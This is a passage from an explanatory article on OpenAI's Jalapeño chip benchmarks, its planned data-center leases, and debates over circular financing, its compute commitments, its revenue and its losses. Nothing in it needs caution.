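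| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times | 1.65 seconds | 5.99 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5 times | 1.56 seconds | 5.31 seconds |

The calculation uses each chip's rated power, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 watts for the GB300. The GB300 therefore still produced somewhat more per chip at its peak, but with twice the rated power.

OpenAI also gave a much larger figure, a 104-fold advantage on DeepSeek R1. This compares the two chips at the fastest response speed the GB300 could reach, where it can serve very few users at once. The figure matters for products that need extremely quick answers, but it is little help in estimating the cost of ordinary use.

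The main tests had Jalapeño generate one token at a time. When Nvidia's GB300 used a method that guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, Jalapeño's lead in peak efficiency narrowed to about 1.5 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*.

Shan and colleagues consider Vera Rubin a fairer comparison, because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and is reaching customers sooner. Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than the best public Vera Rubin results, from July, but the two were almost level on output per dollar. Only the Vera Rubin tests used methods that guess upcoming tokens in advance. These methods can cut the cost per token to between a third and a fifth of what it would otherwise be, so Jalapeño could become considerably cheaper once OpenAI adds them.

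The SemiAnalysis team watched benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that answers computed on Jalapeño to a set of math problems were as accurate as those computed on Nvidia chips. But the speed tests used single exchanges, with about 8,000 tokens going in and 1,000 coming out. AI agents work through long series of steps and keep returning to earlier material, which puts more strain on memory and networking. The results are good evidence that the chip works and is efficient, but they don't yet show how much OpenAI will save on agents, which use a growing share of its compute.

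### The first large site

OpenAI planned to begin installing small numbers of Jalapeño chips by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually through 2027, with most of the chips arriving at the end of that year. They give OpenAI's next goal as 100 megawatts, 1% of the 10 gigawatts in the Broadcom plan.

On December 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI was negotiating a much larger installation. OpenAI would lease a data center from SB Energy, its landlord in Ohio, and fill it with about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips. That would be roughly 240,000 chips, based on SemiAnalysis's figure for the power of each rack. The data center would be on a 1.2-gigawatt site near Austin, Texas, according to *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (Faisal, 2026). The companies had not announced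 a deal, and one person involved said other sites were also under discussion.

The terms of the loan may reduce OpenAI's savings. SB Energy wants to borrow several billion dollars for the building, and lenders were discussing an interest rate in the high teens, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026), although another source said the parties had not settled the rate. At Epoch AI's prices, a 300-megawatt data center would cost about $4.2 billion, excluding the computing hardware. If SB Energy borrowed all of that at 18%, it would pay about $440 million more in interest each year than at the 7.5% Meta paid in west Texas, and it would presumably try to recover the difference through the rent.

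Over five years the extra interest would come to $2.2 billion, about a quarter of the cost of 300 megawatts of ordinary computing hardware implied by Epoch AI's estimate. This is a rough calculation, since SB Energy might repay or refinance the loan early, but it points to a disadvantage of leaving Nvidia. Nvidia has no reason to support a building full of Jalapeño chips as it does the Ohio campus, so SB Energy's lenders would have to rely on OpenAI's credit or find another guarantor.

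### What OpenAI still has to buy

OpenAI did the core design of Jalapeño, with Broadcom contributing specialist knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). It also writes the software that runs models on the chip. Other companies still do most of the physical work:

| Part of the system | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Chip architecture and software | OpenAI |
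| Detailed engineering for manufacture, and network switches | Broadcom |
| Circuit boards and racks | Celestica, with OpenAI |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer |
| High-speed memory | Probably Samsung |
| Conventional processors that control the accelerators | AMD |
| Buildings and power | Mostly cloud companies and landlords |

OpenAI has moved closer to Google's position in chip design, since Google also uses contract manufacturers. The largest remaining difference is in training. Google has TPUs for both training and inference, but OpenAI's Jalapeño chip cannot take over its training work, which still depends on Nvidia and other suppliers. OpenAI is well into developing a second generation of the chip and has begun planning a third.

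OpenAI may benefit from its Jalapeño chips before it has many of them. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), its finance chief argues that having a credible choice of suppliers helps OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline as market conditions change". A supplier has more reason to lower its price if OpenAI can shift work to chips of its own. That threat will be weaker in Ohio, where OpenAI is already committed to Nvidia's systems.

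## Is the financing circular, and can OpenAI pay its bills?

Critics say the financing of OpenAI's deals is circular because suppliers give OpenAI money or credit that it uses to buy from them, which makes demand look stronger than it is. They also say OpenAI has promised to pay more than it can earn. Either criticism could be true without the other, since a supplier can invest in a customer that would have paid anyway, and a company can overspend without its suppliers' help.

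### What circular financing means

The US Federal Reserve reported in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report that GPU makers often guarantee the future value of their chips so that smaller AI companies can borrow to buy them, according to a Chinese summary by 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告*. GPU makers and large cloud companies often own shares in the same borrowers. If demand for AI fell, a chipmaker that did both could lose sales, lose money on its shares in the customer and have to pay on its guarantee at the same time. The Fed concluded that these companies may be far more exposed to a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

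The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of a different problem, that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". An order for a rack of chips is good evidence that people want AI if ChatGPT subscribers pay for it, but weaker evidence if the chipmaker put up the money.

Under its abandoned 2025 plan, Nvidia would have invested $10 billion in OpenAI per gigawatt, a fifth of the $50 billion per gigawatt implied by the Stargate pledge. That fifth could have been circular, but the other 80% would have had to come from OpenAI's customers, other investors, lenders and landlords. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates a lower total of about $41 billion per gigawatt, which would reduce the share from these other sources to 76%.

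Suppose Nvidia had received $30 billion of the $50 billion for computing hardware, though some of that $30 billion would really have gone to other suppliers. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, the hardware would have cost it $7.5 billion to make and deliver. Nvidia would have taken in $30 billion and paid out $17.5 billion, including its $10 billion investment, so it would have come out ahead even if its OpenAI shares had become worthless.

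In that worst case, the investment would have worked like a one-third discount on the chips. But Nvidia would have reported $30 billion in sales, rather than the $20 billion it would have reported if it had cut its price by a third. The critics are right that such a deal can make sales look better than they are. However, other people's money would still have paid for two thirds of the sales, so Nvidia would not have been only paying itself.

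The share purchase that replaced the plan was less circular. Nvidia's $30 billion did not depend on chip orders, and it is about 8% of what 12 gigawatts of computing hardware would cost at Epoch AI's price. Nvidia's support has since shifted from cash to credit. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was discussing a $250 billion guarantee for the Ohio campus and another $350 billion of chip financing, and that critics called this structure circular. Three weeks later Nvidia signed a guarantee capped at $105 billion, which does not cover the chips.

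Estimates for the whole industry are much larger. An International Monetary Fund report attributed $1.4 trillion of circular orders to just 14 deals, on $650 billion of loans, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. (That figure matches Altman's $1.4 trillion only by coincidence.)

### Is this the telecom boom again?

Critics often compare Nvidia with the companies that sold telephone and internet equipment around 2000. Lucent, the largest American one, lent money to young telecom companies so they could buy its equipment. In 1998 it agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which was building wireless networks for businesses. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, and Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent.

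Nvidia rejected the comparison in a November 2025 memo to Wall Street analysts, saying that, unlike Lucent, it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue. That claim became harder to defend in August 2026, when Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the value of OpenAI's Ohio data centers, which will use only Nvidia systems. Nvidia could still argue that it would have sold the chips anyway, since they are scarce.

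The comparison fails most clearly on demand. Telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than they could use, and much of it carried no traffic for years. AI companies are using their chips as fast as suppliers can install them, and Google Cloud's doubled revenue shows that many customers besides OpenAI are paying for computing power.

Another difference is that the biggest buyers today are rich. The Fed noted that strong cash flow had reduced the large cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until this year, 樊 reports. That protection is weakening. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that combined capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, their combined operating cash flow. OpenAI has never had strong cash flow, and in that respect it is closer to Winstar than to Google.

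A bust could be worse this time in one way, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. Unused fiber stayed useful for decades, and later internet companies bought it cheaply. The buildings and power connections do last longer than the chips.

Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, an American think tank, argued in late 2025 that data-center companies' cash flows did not cover their debts, that their collateral was losing value, and that circular financing made each company depend on the growth of the others. According to an analysis quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Yet More AI Bubble Worries, Now on Debt Side* (2025), tenants will need several rounds of increasingly expensive equipment during a single lease, so a landlord may lose its tenant long before the lease ends.

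Arun now worries less about a "maturity wall", when many loans fall due at about the same time, because new bond sales have pushed it back, according to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026). He still worries that the industry depends on a few companies and that the length of its debts doesn't match the life of its assets. Both concerns apply to the Ohio campus, which has one tenant and a 20-year lease, while Altman counts the cost of equipment over five years.

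### "OpenAI will pay the lease"

Asked who would pay in Ohio, Huang replied, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." This is correct unless OpenAI defaults, the only case in which Nvidia would pay. OpenAI has also agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays under the guarantee, so on paper OpenAI always bears the cost.

Nvidia would most need the reimbursement clause after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent, when OpenAI would be least able to reimburse it. If Nvidia paid $3.7 billion on one phase of the campus and OpenAI's creditors eventually recovered 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would get back about $740 million and lose nearly $3 billion. It would recover more if OpenAI's cash shortage proved temporary.

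Nvidia also argues that another company could use the site. Whether one would want it depends on why OpenAI defaulted. If OpenAI had lost its customers to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more computing power and might want to take over a finished campus with its own power supply. Nvidia might then owe little or nothing. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, the landlord would need a tenant when other data centers were also empty, and few companies are large enough to rent several gigawatts even in good times. Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips then.

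Huang's answer covers only the most likely outcome, that OpenAI pays. Lenders needed Nvidia's guarantee because they weren't sure OpenAI would pay for 20 years.

Guarantees like this one are still a small part of the industry's promises. The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven large technology companies. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the total from company filings in *How to Read an AI Headline* and found $115 billion of guarantees for other companies, about 4% of the total. Nvidia signed its Ohio guarantee after the date of those filings, and adding it raises the share to about 7%. Most of the rest is the companies' own leases and orders. The Fed's total includes Oracle's and Nvidia's obligations but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI is not one of the seven.

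### How much has OpenAI promised?

The best-known figure for OpenAI's commitments, about $1.4 trillion over eight years, comes from Altman's post on X on November 6, 2025. A month later, Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) repeated the total and added that OpenAI would spend more if it could. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030.

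The new $600 billion figure may not measure the same thing as the earlier $1.4 trillion, though CNBC presented it as a reduction. It ends in 2030, about three years earlier. Altman had also matched the larger sum to 30 gigawatts, which put it close to the full cost of building them. Landlords and cloud companies will pay much of that cost first and recover it through rent over many years. OpenAI has probably lowered its plans, but by much less than the $800 billion difference between the two figures.

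Neither figure is a total of signed contracts. The companies' announcements give prices for some of the deals, including three smaller ones with Amazon, the cloud company CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras:

| Supplier | Announced price | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion over roughly five years | Signed, but most of the capacity is still to come |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Agreed, with no public payment schedule |
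| Amazon | $138 billion over about eight years | Signed in two stages, in November 2025 and February 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Signed, but the price is a maximum |
| Cerebras | More than $10 billion | Signed |
| SB Energy (Ohio) | Not public | 20-year lease, conditional on permits and financing |
| AMD | Not public | One of six gigawatts is binding |
| Broadcom | Not public | 10 gigawatts planned, with small first installations |
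| Nvidia | Not public | About 12 gigawatts, including plans as well as commitments |

The five published prices add up to about $720 billion. This total leaves out the chip deals, because Oracle's price already includes the chips it installs and adding them would count some costs twice. It is probably the best available estimate of what OpenAI has signed, but the Ohio rent alone could add well over $100 billion. Epoch AI's estimate implies that 8 gigawatts of buildings and equipment, without the computers, would cost about $112 billion. OpenAI could also owe less if it can leave some contracts early or delay them, but the companies have not published their cancellation terms.

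### Revenue and losses

OpenAI's annualized revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), The Wall Street Journal found that it had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". News reports in September had given a figure of $70 billion, but Axios later explained that this counted sales through partners in full.

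The Oracle contract will cost an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI doesn't owe that much yet because Oracle has delivered only a small part of the capacity, but at full use the contract would cost more than OpenAI's current annual revenue. Amazon's contract adds about $17 billion a year, and Azure purchases add another $36 billion if OpenAI spreads them evenly through 2032. The three suppliers' total of about $113 billion a year is close to the $120 billion a year OpenAI would average if it spent $600 billion from 2026 to 2030.

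In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, which was almost three times its revenue a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that rate, the $122 billion it raised by April would cover less than three years of losses, and OpenAI has not yet started paying its largest bills.

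The plan depends on growth. In February, CNBC reported that OpenAI forecast more than $280 billion in revenue for 2030. To get there from $50 billion, OpenAI would have to grow by about 54% a year for four years. That is much slower than its growth over the past year, but revenue was flat in October and November. Two months are too few to establish a trend, but if revenue stayed flat for a year, OpenAI could not make the Oracle payments without a great deal of new money.

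Outside analysts had doubts well before the slowdown. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told the Financial Times in October 2025 that OpenAI was in no position to make such commitments. The next month, the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030, even if its revenue rose above $200 billion a year. The funding round OpenAI closed at the end of March 2026 would cover more than half of that. Going by HSBC's estimate, OpenAI's problem seems serious but solvable, as long as investors keep buying its shares.

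### How Altman answers

In the autumn of 2025 Brad Gerstner, an investor in OpenAI, asked Altman on the podcast *BG2* how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. In his first public answer, Altman impatiently said that revenue was well above $13 billion and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. The 2026 funding round confirmed that plenty of people wanted to buy OpenAI shares, but that demand did not explain how the company would pay.

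Altman gave a fuller answer in his November 6 post, after his finance chief, Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI was looking for banks, private investors and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She also mentioned a federal "backstop", but withdrew the word the same day. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States. He expected annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025 and reach hundreds of billions by 2030.

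The first revenue forecast came true, and OpenAI has not announced any government guarantee for its data centers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SB Energy says it has no agreement with any government body on funding the power plants in Ohio. But Friar was right that the financing needed a guarantor, and OpenAI found a private one in Nvidia.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI might sell computing power directly to other companies. This would give it a use for spare capacity, as Google has with its cloud business. But the idea has the same weakness as Nvidia's plan to find another tenant in Ohio, because OpenAI would be most likely to have spare capacity when other companies did too.

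In October 2026 he defended the spending by pointing to how much revenue each gigawatt brings in. Figures that Friar published in January allow a rough test:

| Year | Computing capacity | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | More than $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

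Revenue grew almost exactly in line with capacity for two years, which supports Altman's view that OpenAI could sell more if it had more compute. This doesn't prove that the added compute caused the growth, because OpenAI also bought more compute when it expected more customers.

The figures for profit are less encouraging. A gigawatt that earns $10.5 billion a year would cover Epoch AI's estimated cost of $8.5 billion, but not the $13.3 billion a year implied by the Oracle contract. OpenAI also has to pay its staff and give Microsoft a share of its revenue, so each gigawatt has to earn considerably more than it did in 2025. That is possible, because newer chips produce more tokens from the same power and OpenAI can charge more for agents that do valuable work. But competition could push prices down until customers get most of the savings from newer chips.

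### Who would lose the money

If OpenAI could not pay, it would probably try to renegotiate before it defaulted. Its suppliers would have good reason to agree. Oracle, for example, is counting on OpenAI for much of its future revenue. Construction delays would also postpone some of the bills.

Lenders would still be at risk. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that developers use long leases to borrow for construction, and that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold some of the riskier debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, utilities and related borrowers, though only part of that relates to OpenAI. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that complicated financing can worsen a market fall because "it is hard to know where risk resides".
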